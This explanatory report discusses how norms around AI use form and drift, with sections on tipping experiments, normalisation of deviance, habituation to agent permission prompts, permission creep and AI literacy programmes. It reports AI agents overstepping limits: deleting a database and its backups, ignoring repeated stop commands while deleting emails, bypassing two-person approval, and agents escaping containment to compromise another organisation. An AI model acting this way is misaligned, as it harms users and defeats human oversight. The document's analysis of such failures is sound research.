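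The old name survived in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent. The largest of these minorities was 21 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, most ordinary participants adopted the new name. Between 72 and 100 per cent did so where the minority was 25 to 27 per cent, and all did where it was 31 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the result from failure to success.

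The researchers' model assumes that people choose the name most likely to pay off, judging by the names their last dozen or so partners used. When a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, a typical participant encounters it in about three of twelve rounds and keeps the old one. A few encounter it more often by chance and switch, so everyone else encounters it more often too. Below the tipping point, too few people switch to sustain this process, and those who do eventually switch back. The model predicted 80 per cent of participants' choices, and for large groups it predicts a tipping point of 24.3 per cent.

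Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, a smaller minority can shift people with shorter memories, while people biased towards the old convention require a slightly larger one. The participants in their experiment had no such bias, and the payments strongly favoured coordination. Anyone in a group could also meet anyone else, according to the supplementary materials, but this is rarely true in a large company or a country.

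The experiment changed what Bicchieri calls a convention, not a social norm. Any name would do as long as everyone used it, whereas an analyst who discloses AI help may lose credit for her work even if a quarter of her colleagues already disclose. Nobody in the experiment was committed to defending the old name, but a company that profits from a norm may spend heavily to keep it. Outside the laboratory, minorities trying to change a norm often have help from the law, as campaigners against smoking and drink-driving did.

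The laboratory study *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* calls it a major challenge to predict when a society will reach a tipping point. The naming experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist in small groups that need to coordinate, but it gives little reason to expect that persuading a quarter of a workforce to check AI output would lead the rest to do the same.

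### Evidence on norms about AI

Research on AI norms has mostly examined whether people use AI, rather than how carefully they use it. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked participants in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. In different versions of the story, the employee notices that either the boss or colleagues usually consult an AI tool or a senior analyst for such work. The employee then consults one of the two, and the client is unhappy with the report. The 245 participants included in the analysis rated their regret from 1 to 5.

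| Average regret | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Employee used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Going against the norm added 0.25 points to regret on average, and using AI instead of asking an analyst added 0.89. The averages in the table show that people who had used AI regretted it less if others did the same, while people who had asked an analyst felt about the same either way. Whether the norm came from the boss or from colleagues made no significant difference.

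Kornowicz and colleagues built on earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which found a stronger effect of norms. In those experiments, when AI was the norm, participants who followed it came to favour AI over human advice. Kornowicz and colleagues found only a weaker aversion to AI, and suggest that the difference may come from how they measured regret or from the lower stakes in their story.

The experiment measured imagined regret over a choice that participants did not make, so it can't show how norms change decisions. It suggests that people would regret AI's failures less if using AI were the norm in their workplace. That could encourage people to try a useful tool, but it could also weaken their motive to check its output. Kornowicz and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how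 accurate it was.

People can also misjudge the norm. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* found that participants underestimated how much others liked AI, both in a survey and in three experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. This mistake had a medium-sized effect on their own intention to adopt AI, partly by changing how risky AI seemed and how much they thought using it would achieve, so people apparently treat others' reluctance as evidence about the technology.

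Companion chatbots carry a clearer stigma. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) surveyed 1,989 Americans online about using AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance, varying features such as price and privacy. Respondents were most interested in practical uses and least interested in romance. Making a service free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which suggests that people worry about what using such a service would imply about them.

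Participants also rated other people's interest higher than their own, especially for the less popular uses. Ash and colleagues conclude that stigma leads people to understate their interest. After correcting for this, they estimate that a free romantic companion would leave its users better off. But participants may instead have misjudged others. Bicchieri describes blood donors who give without payment but expect others to want money for it, and someone uninterested in an AI partner may likewise imagine that lonelier people want one. The estimate also relies on what people want now, which may not reflect any dependence that develops later.

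Among students, peer influence seems to work partly by changing what they think of the tool. Pitts and Motamedi (2026, *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*) surveyed 229 students and found no significant direct link between perceived social pressure and the intention to use chatbots for learning. They did find a significant indirect link through beliefs such as how useful or enjoyable chatbots are. For example, a student whose friends recommend a chatbot may come to see it as useful and then plan to use it.

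The survey can't establish that order of events, because students who already like chatbots may choose friends who like them too, or notice approval more easily. Pitts and Motamedi also cite a Dutch study that did find a direct link between social influence and students' acceptance of AI. In that study, the institution's policy affected how closely students' use of AI matched their intentions.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs about others

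Pluralistic ignorance can sustain an unpopular norm. Bicchieri describes how women who dislike wearing a veil may take other women's compliance as a sign of religious conviction, and so comply themselves. Norm correction campaigns try to change this by surveying a group's opinions and its members' guesses about those opinions, then publishing the difference. If people were holding back because they thought they were alone in their views, some should then speak up or change what they do.

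Climate policy is an example of how badly people can misjudge what others think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Between 66 and 80 per cent of the public supported each of the four climate policies, but participants guessed, on average, between 37 and 43 per cent. People in every state and every demographic group guessed too low.

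Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors in estimates of public opinion among people who consumed conservative news or lived in more conservative states, although their data can't establish what caused the errors. They also note that beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind real changes. A similar lag could easily occur with AI, where opinion has sometimes moved considerably within a year.

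Telling people how common pro-climate views really are had little effect in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants had underestimated how common these views were by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the real figures may have made them slightly more willing to express their own pro-climate opinions, but the estimated effect was too small to rule out zero.

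Correcting people's estimates of public support worked better for policies meant to protect future generations, such as having Congress assess the long-term effects of new laws. In American surveys from 2024, at least 69.9 per cent of adults supported each of 20 such policies, and people underestimated that support by 28 to 46 percentage points. In a later experiment with 796 adults, half saw bar charts of the real support for ten of these policies. Their average estimate of public support rose from 52 to 76 per cent. Their own support averaged 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 among those who saw no charts.

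The results may differ because many people had probably never thought about these policies, whereas most already had a view on climate change. Participants in the future-generations experiment also gave their opinions immediately after seeing the charts, when agreeing with the majority required no sacrifice. Neither result shows that correction produces lasting changes in behaviour.

### When correction backfires

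Accurate information about what others do can make some people's behaviour worse. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households learned how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their use. Adding a smiley face to show approval of low use prevented the increase.

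Publicising bad behaviour carries a similar risk. At Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that visitors stole more wood when signs said that many past visitors had taken some than when signs asked them not to take any. A poster warning that a quarter of employees see careless AI use as normal might reassure careless employees and lead others to think that checking is optional.

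Correcting people's beliefs about others' attitudes can also work as intended without making AI use safer. If people underestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for AI, telling them the truth should make them more willing to use it, and *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* suggests using correction to promote acceptance. But learning that colleagues are enthusiastic gives people no reason to check the AI's answers. Part of the effect might come from AI seeming less risky, even though the AI itself would be the same.

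A campaign for caution would need to correct people's underestimates of how many others favour it. Suppose 80 per cent of a firm's staff think people should check AI-written figures before sending them to a client, but most believe that only 40 per cent agree. Publishing the real figure could make it easier to ask a colleague whether they have checked. If the real figure were only 30 per cent, publishing it would do harm by showing less support than staff had assumed, and the firm would do better to explain why checking matters or to require it.

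It is often hard to measure how common a behaviour is when people hide it. If students in the Chicago survey underreported their own AI use, a campaign based on its results would replace a roughly correct belief with a false one. It would tell students that 60 per cent of their peers use AI, not the 90 per cent they believed.

### Whether norm messages manipulate people

Critics can object that norm messages exploit the wish to fit in instead of giving people reasons. Most colleagues' trust in a chatbot is weak evidence that it is trustworthy, especially if each trusts it because the others do. Bicchieri argues that people often follow norms automatically, in response to cues, and that this makes norms open to manipulation. She finds the idea attractive because governments could encourage good behaviour cheaply. Her example is an Italian beach poster that asks sailors not to pollute "your"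 sea, whereas Swedish appeals refer to "our" environment.

The same methods can be used for worse ends. Centola and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the Chinese government pays people to join online discussions anonymously and steer them away from public grievances. An AI company could likewise hire people to pose as satisfied users. A message can also mislead people even if it is true. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that wording that presents AI use as a norm could persuade reluctant people even when few others have adopted AI.

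Defenders of norm correction can reply that people already act on beliefs about others, and that leaving those beliefs wrong does not make them freer. An employee who learns that most of her colleagues want AI use disclosed can still disagree with them, but she no longer has to guess what they think. This is a good defence of messages that are accurate and open about their source, but it doesn't cover hidden confederates, who are effective only if people do not know about them.

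Deciding which true figures to publish is harder. An employer who wants staff to use AI more could announce that 70 per cent of them like it and leave out that 80 per cent want its output checked. Publishing both figures, with the survey questions and who paid for the survey, would make the message fairer and probably safer.

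## How norms drift without anyone choosing it

Norms can also loosen when nobody is trying to change them. Research on accidents, fisheries and computer security describes three processes that could cause this. In normalisation of deviance, people come to judge a risk as acceptable. With shifting baselines, they come to compare the present with a different standard, and with habituation, they become less attentive to warnings.

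### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of the booster rockets. The booster manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at lift-off. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who named the process, at first thought managers had knowingly broken rules. She found in the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure and had come to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

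*System Effects* describes how this belief grew. After a flight with damage, the next one often had less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem and understood its cause. When damage exceeded the range they had accepted, they blamed unusual circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Damage eventually became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Safe returns strengthened the belief, and past decisions to fly became part of the case for flying again.

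The rules for certifying turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines also loosened, as the physicist Richard Feynman describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report. NASA seems to have originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. After some blades cracked, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest of those cracks had appeared, which left no safety margin. Officials then argued that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

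Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped this. One was pressure to keep to the launch schedule. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay them to analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The other was what she calls structural secrecy. The people responsible for oversight depended on the project engineers for information, so they inherited the engineers' view of the risk.

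The problem persisted after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. NASA had been flying with foam damage for years. The investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. NASA had moved managers and rewritten procedures after Challenger, but its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

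Normalisation of deviance among AI users might start with a lawyer whose firm requires her to look up every case a chatbot cites. She skips this once before a deadline and nothing happens, so she skips it again. To show that deviance has been normalised, researchers would have to follow people like her over time and find that they check less after each uneventful breach. They would also have to find that these people now consider unchecked citations acceptable, since someone who still thinks skipping the check is wrong has not normalised it.

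Her reaction to near misses would be especially informative. If she catches an invented case an hour before filing, she could conclude that she needs to check more, or that a quick look at the end is enough. The second conclusion would resemble how NASA interpreted damage that hadn't led to disaster.

### Competition and small steps

Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, gives a similar account centred on competition. Organisations have limited money and time, and their rivals are trying to do the same work. They save a little by relaxing a rule, see no harm, and relax it again. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, and no single step is large enough to cause alarm.

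The savings are also much easier to see than the risk. Dekker calls this a feedback imbalance. A manager who lets staff send AI-drafted reports without reading them can count the hours saved by the end of the week. Nobody can tell her how much safety she gave up, so her figures make the office look more efficient with no loss of safety.

Dekker's main example comes from finance. A formula published in 2000, the Gaussian copula, expressed the chance that different groups of mortgages would default together as a single number. Investors, banks, ratings agencies and regulators all adopted it, partly because everyone else had, and firms that refused risked losing business. Its users relied on that number and stopped looking at the quality of the underlying loans. An office does something similar when everyone reads the chatbot's summary instead of the original document.

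Investigators look for drift after something has gone wrong, and they seldom study organisations that were right to relax a rule. Because Vaughan and Dekker built their accounts from disasters, they give good evidence of how drift happens, but not of how often relaxing a rule leads to harm.

### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks and does the same, so no generation sees the full decline.

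This can happen within a lifetime. Old fishers in the Gulf of California had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Yet few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered those times were still alive.

Workplaces replace their members faster than fishing communities do. Suppose each intake of employees checks AI output 10 per cent less often than the intake that trained it. After five steps, checking has fallen to 59 per cent of its original level, but no intake has seen more than a small part of the fall. Unlike normalisation of deviance, this does not require any individual to become more careless, because newcomers may be following exactly the norm they found when they arrived.

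Researchers could test for shifting baselines by comparing people who started using AI at different times. They could ask people who began in 2023 and people who began in 2026 how much checking of AI answers is normal now, and how much was normal in 2023. If baselines have shifted, the newer users will accept less checking and will not know that people used to do more. The comparison has to allow for better products, since someone who started with a more accurate chatbot may be right to expect less checking. Asking about a risk that has changed little would avoid this problem.

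### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. The first time an AI agent asks for permission to run a command, its user reads the request. By the hundredth, she may press "yes" as soon as the request appears, without taking in what it says. This differs from normalising the risk, which would mean she had decided that the commands were safe.

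Using brain scans and eye tracking, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people paid less attention to computer security warnings as they saw them repeatedly. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. Yet people still heed some familiar warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked past less than a quarter of those about malicious software and phishing, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms. People may keep heeding warnings that are rare and usually right.

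It can be hard to identify habituation from a single case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 reported incidents in which AI agents failed the people using or encountering them. One is a car crash that killed a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He may have stopped noticing the warnings, or he may have noticed every one and judged that the car could drive without him.

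With AI agents, researchers could tell these apart by recording how long people look at each request and asking them afterwards what it said. They could also slip a clearly harmful request into a test project. If habituation is the cause, people will approve it more often after a hundred harmless requests than after five, and a break or a new design will make them more alert again.

### Why personal experience does not correct the mistake

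One might expect people who take too many risks with AI to learn from the results. For rare harms, most of them never get the chance. Suppose that letting an AI agent act without approval causes serious harm once in 10,000 sessions, and that every session carries the same risk. The probability that someone gets through 750 sessions without harm is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^750 ≈ 0.93

At a rate of one serious harm per 10,000 sessions, about 93 per cent of people with 750 sessions each have seen no serious harm. Yet a million such users have suffered about 75,000 serious harms between them.

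A clean record is very weak evidence that a way of working is safe. If approving every action would cut the risk of harm to one in 100,000 per session, about 99 per cent of people who did this would have a clean record after 750 sessions, as would 93 per cent of those who approved nothing. Almost everyone in either group could truthfully say that their way of working had never caused a problem. A person would need about 30,000 sessions without harm to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below one in 10,000.

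Feynman made the same point about the shuttle. Engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger, NASA had completed 24 flights without a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of such a run was still 79 per cent, so the run gave managers little reason to prefer their own figure.

If serious harm were more frequent, say once in 100 sessions, only about one user in 1,900 would reach 750 sessions without it. Experience can therefore make people good judges of a chatbot's everyday errors but leave them wrong about its worst ones. Judging the everyday errors well may even make them more confident about the worst ones.

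Counting harms across many users can correct the belief, because 75,000 cases are hard to miss. A company, an insurer or a public register of incidents could do this, but would miss the harms that people don't recognise or report. If a thief uses a password six months after an agent exposed it, for example, the victim may never connect the two.

### What experienced users of an AI agent do

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asks users to approve each action. Users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it work without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works.

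Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own), compared with about 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

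The rise in auto-approval could mean that users are becoming less careful. Normalisation of deviance would produce such a rise, since each uneventful session makes manual approval seem less necessary. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, suggests instead that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would explain why they interrupt more, while people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

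The shift from approving each step to auto-approving probably does not, on its own, explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose users who approve each step and users who auto-approve each interrupt at a fixed rate, and their sessions are equally long. A rise in auto-approval from 20 to 40 per cent would then increase interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent only if the rate were about 1 per cent for users who approve each step and 21 per cent for those who auto-approve. A gap that wide is possible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

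Most interruptions were not obviously about safety. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help, or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the published categories do not show how many interruptions prevented harm.

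The experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who quit after a bad experience would not be among them. Some who stayed may have preferred auto-approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

Watching an agent protects people only if they have time to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, an agent began deleting a woman's emails in bulk and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, 54 involved agents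 working with high autonomy. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. The argument is reasonable, because approving an action without reading it protects nobody. Anthropic's figures suggest that at least some experienced users still supervise the agent, but the figures can't show that watching it catches as many dangerous actions as carefully approving each one would.

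### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An AI agent can also gain freedom without anyone becoming less careful. Someone gives it access for one task, the task ends, and the access remains. Wang and colleagues call this overextension of delegated authority. They found it in 44 of the 695 incidents they examined, and 28 of those 44 involved highly autonomous agents.

In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, so it could bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

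Old permissions can cause trouble even when the AI does little on its own. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private, because those changes did not affect the stored copies.

Wang and colleagues compared separate incidents rather than following the same users over time, so they can't say how quickly permissions typically widen. Their cases do show that better habits would not be enough. Permissions that expire unless renewed would limit this kind of drift even if users forgot granting them.

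### When less checking is the right response

Checking a tool less can be an improvement if the tool becomes more reliable or its users learn where it fails. People rarely redo a calculator's sums by hand, for example, and they are right not to. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, which weakens the evidence, but the pattern is consistent with users learning when they need to intervene.

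Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how likely an error is and how much damage the error would do. If a check takes two minutes and always works, and a missed error wastes an hour, checking saves time on average only when more than one answer in 30 is wrong. Someone who stops checking after the error rate falls from one in 10 to one in 100 has made a good decision. But the same person would be reckless to stop checking a task where an error would lose 1,000 hours of work, as the loss of a customer database might, because checking that task saves time on average even when only one answer in 10,000 is wrong.

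People have sometimes become more wary of AI as its use spread. Americans grew more concerned about it in the months after ChatGPT's release. In Stack Overflow's annual survey of software developers, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 per cent in 2024 to 84 per cent in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31 to 46 per cent. This does not prove that developers check the tools' output more, however.

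### Telling drift from learning

Both drift and learning can lead people to check less often, so counting checks can't distinguish between them. It is more useful to ask whether people check less where it is safe to do so. The table lists some measurements that would help answer this for AI agents.

| What to measure | If care is eroding | If users are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions planted in test projects | Experienced users miss more of them than new users do | Experienced users catch as many or more |
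| Where auto-approval increases | Everywhere, including work on live customer data | Mainly where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo |
| Response to a newly discovered failure | Little change, or a brief burst of caution | More checking of the affected tasks until someone fixes the fault |
| Response to deadlines | Checks disappear and do not return | Little lasting change |
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly after the damage | Mostly before a risky action |

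Planting errors would probably be the most convincing test, because it shows directly which errors each way of supervising an agent catches. It also works even though serious harm is rare, because researchers can plant as many errors as they need. Participants would have to agree to the study without knowing when the errors would come.

Researchers should follow the same people over time, including those who stop using the product. A company could also randomly assign new users to start with either auto-approval or manual approval of every step, in projects where mistakes do little damage. If the two groups still behaved differently months later, the initial setting would explain part of what looks like growing trust. Results may differ by type of failure, because a programmer can become better at spotting faulty code while paying less attention to what the agent is allowed to delete.

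If fewer employees disclose that AI helped with a report, they may be hiding its use, or they may consider it as unremarkable as using a spell-checker. Repeating a list experiment every year would show whether unadmitted use is growing, and asking readers what they assume about such reports would show whether anyone is still misled.

Researchers could track how often the same people paste private medical or client details into a chatbot. An increase would suggest learning if it were limited to services that protect the data, and drift if people shared just as much with services that don't.

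### The same question about AI companies

AI companies may drift as well, and users can't see it happen. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares these companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It finds the same conditions in each: pressure to produce, confidence based on past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and independent oversight that grows weaker.

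The closest parallel to how AI companies are overseen is Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification work that the American aviation regulator nominally supervised. Leading AI companies write their own safety policies, test their own models against them and decide whether the results allow a release. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every step of such a process and still become less safe, because each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to justify.

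Barkett and colleagues concede that they are arguing by analogy and that "consistency is not proof". AI companies revise their safety policies often, and a revision can mean that standards are slipping or that the company has learned something. AI developers also know much more about the danger of slipping standards than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain. A company can also pool the experience of millions of users, which gives it better evidence about rare harms than any individual has, but that evidence is less useful for a new model that can do things no earlier model could.

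To test whether companies are learning or normalising risk, Barkett and colleagues propose coding successive versions of each company's safety policies and comparing the changes with a timeline of events. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if they are normalising risk. Researchers could start with the July 2026 incident in which, OpenAI reported, agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems, and compare what companies changed after it with what they changed after a rival's release.

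## National AI literacy programmes and what they have measured

Governments have tried to raise public competence mostly by teaching AI literacy in schools, at work and through free online courses. Organisers can measure how many people a course reaches, how many complete it, what they learn, and whether they behave differently afterwards. Changes in behaviour matter most for safety, but most published figures measure reach, which is easiest to count.

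### Finland's Elements of AI

Elements of AI is a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company now called MinnaLearn launched in 2018. The original plan was to teach the basics of AI to 1 per cent of Finns, or about 55,000 people. Aschemann explains in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that public and private money pays for the course, and that its six chapters take 5 to 10 hours each. To earn a certificate, students must complete 90 per cent of the exercises and get at least half of those right, so they can pass with 45 per cent of all the exercises correct.

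More than 2 million people have signed up for *Elements of AI*, an online course from MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki, according to the course's website. The site does not give the number of graduates. *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports a completion rate of 15.9 per cent in 2021. At that rate, 2 million sign-ups would produce about 318,000 graduates, but the rate may have changed.

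The figures for Finland conflict. FCAI quotes the university's rector as saying that about 2 per cent of Finns had completed the course. But the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* reports that "more than two per cent" had attended it. At the average completion rate, about one in eight Finns would have had to enrol for 2 per cent to complete the course. Either Finns are far more likely to finish than other students, or the rector's figure includes people who only started.

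The certificate shows that someone could do the exercises, but not how much they learned, because the rules don't require a test at the start. One graduate on the course's site describes feeling comfortable discussing AI in a business context, which is better evidence of confidence than of competence.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap programme, announced in February 2025, runs in upper secondary schools. Apolitical's case study *AI Leap* reports that teachers got premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025, along with training and groups where they compare what works in class. Students in grades 10 and 11 got a learning app, ITI, in late January 2026, after a change in the law allowed schools to use AI applications in formal teaching.

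OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built ITI on ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, ChatGPT writes one, whereas ITI first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Its developers test it against 19 criteria, including whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, split equally between the education ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. In his slides, the programme's head, Ivo Visak (2026), mentions more than €1 million from over 30 private supporters, so it is unclear whether the private partners contributed their full half.

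The share of students using the app each week depends on whether it is calculated from activated accounts or from licences. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. Visak's *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* reports that about 12,500 had opened accounts by the end of the school year, and that between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month that spring. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* gives a later figure of about 3,200 weekly users, or one in six students with a licence, which is similar to the number of weekly users in March.

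Teachers' use is also hard to measure. In a survey in late 2024, 47 per cent of teachers had never used AI in their work, but in spring 2026, 95 per cent of nearly 800 teachers had, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). That suggests a rise of 42 percentage points, from 53 to 95 per cent, while Apolitical reports a rise of 20 points over the programme's first year. Some of the increase probably came before AI Leap began, and teachers who answer a survey about its training may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

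The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of how the ITI app affects learning. The study includes more than 9,000 students and combines their chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation and self-regulation. But a student could learn more mathematics with ITI without getting better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, so the trial would have to test that skill separately. AI Leap's chief operations officer told Irish legislators that it is waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

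### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The US Department of Labor published a voluntary AI literacy framework in February 2026 for the agencies and colleges that train workers. It covers how AI works, what it is useful for, how to instruct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. States can pay for AI literacy training with existing federal job-training funds.

A federal advisory committee recommended a national AI literacy campaign in 2023, and a bipartisan AI literacy bill followed, as Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia describe. In 2024 and again in 2025, Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department run a public campaign about AI's benefits, risks and presence in daily life. Such a campaign could reach people who would never enrol in a course, but it would have less time to teach each of them.

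When Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia wrote their essay, the United Kingdom had no nationwide programme. In June 2025 the government and a group of companies, including Google and Microsoft, promised to teach AI skills to 7.5 million workers by 2030. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million and reported that the partnership had delivered a million courses. One worker can take several courses, and some last less than 20 minutes, so the number of trained workers could be far lower than a million.

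China has gone furthest in making AI lessons compulsory. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. The education ministry aims to make AI education nearly universal in primary and secondary schools by 2030. Its guidelines start with hands-on experience in primary school and move on to projects in upper secondary school. They bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own. Compulsory lessons reach children who would not choose to take them. But Beijing's requirement is for hours of teaching, so a school can meet it even if its pupils do not learn to question an AI's wrong answers.

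### The duty on employers in EU law

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, made organisations responsible for their staff's AI literacy. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work, such as an advertising agency whose staff write copy with ChatGPT. Under the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, organisations had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf, such as contractors. They had to consider what these people already knew, how they would use the system, and whom it would affect.

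The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the law changed, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might often be "ineffective and insufficient". As an example, the Commission said that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should know about risks such as invented facts, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*.

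In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the main responsibility for AI literacy to itself and the member states. According to Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, supported this, but the European Parliament and data protection authorities objected. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and keeps a weaker duty on organisations. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

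The Commission and member states must also help organisations, especially smaller ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The regulation's stated reasons for the change are the burden on smaller firms and feedback that strict requirements did not suit every organisation.

Training therefore remains compulsory, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means". The old text also required only an organisation's best efforts, so the main change is that there is no longer a "sufficient" level of AI literacy to aim for. Suppose a regulator finds that a bank's staff routinely accept figures a chatbot has invented. Before the change, it could ask whether the bank had done its best to bring them up to that level. Now the bank can more easily defend itself by showing that it ran a suitable course.

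Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that stricter training rules cover organisations that use high-risk systems, including some used in employment and education. The amendment delays the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. Organisations do not need a certificate and can keep their own training records, but attendance records do not show what people learned.

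Article 4 also does little for people outside work. It may protect a patient indirectly by requiring a hospital to train its staff, but nobody has to train someone who asks a chatbot about medicines at home.

### A before-and-after evaluation

*Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an online AI course for the general public that combined recorded lectures, live sessions and reflective assignments. The researchers presented the results at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 (49 per cent) finished. In questionnaires before and after the course, participants' scores for awareness, use and evaluation of AI rose by statistically significant amounts, and their attitudes towards AI became more positive.

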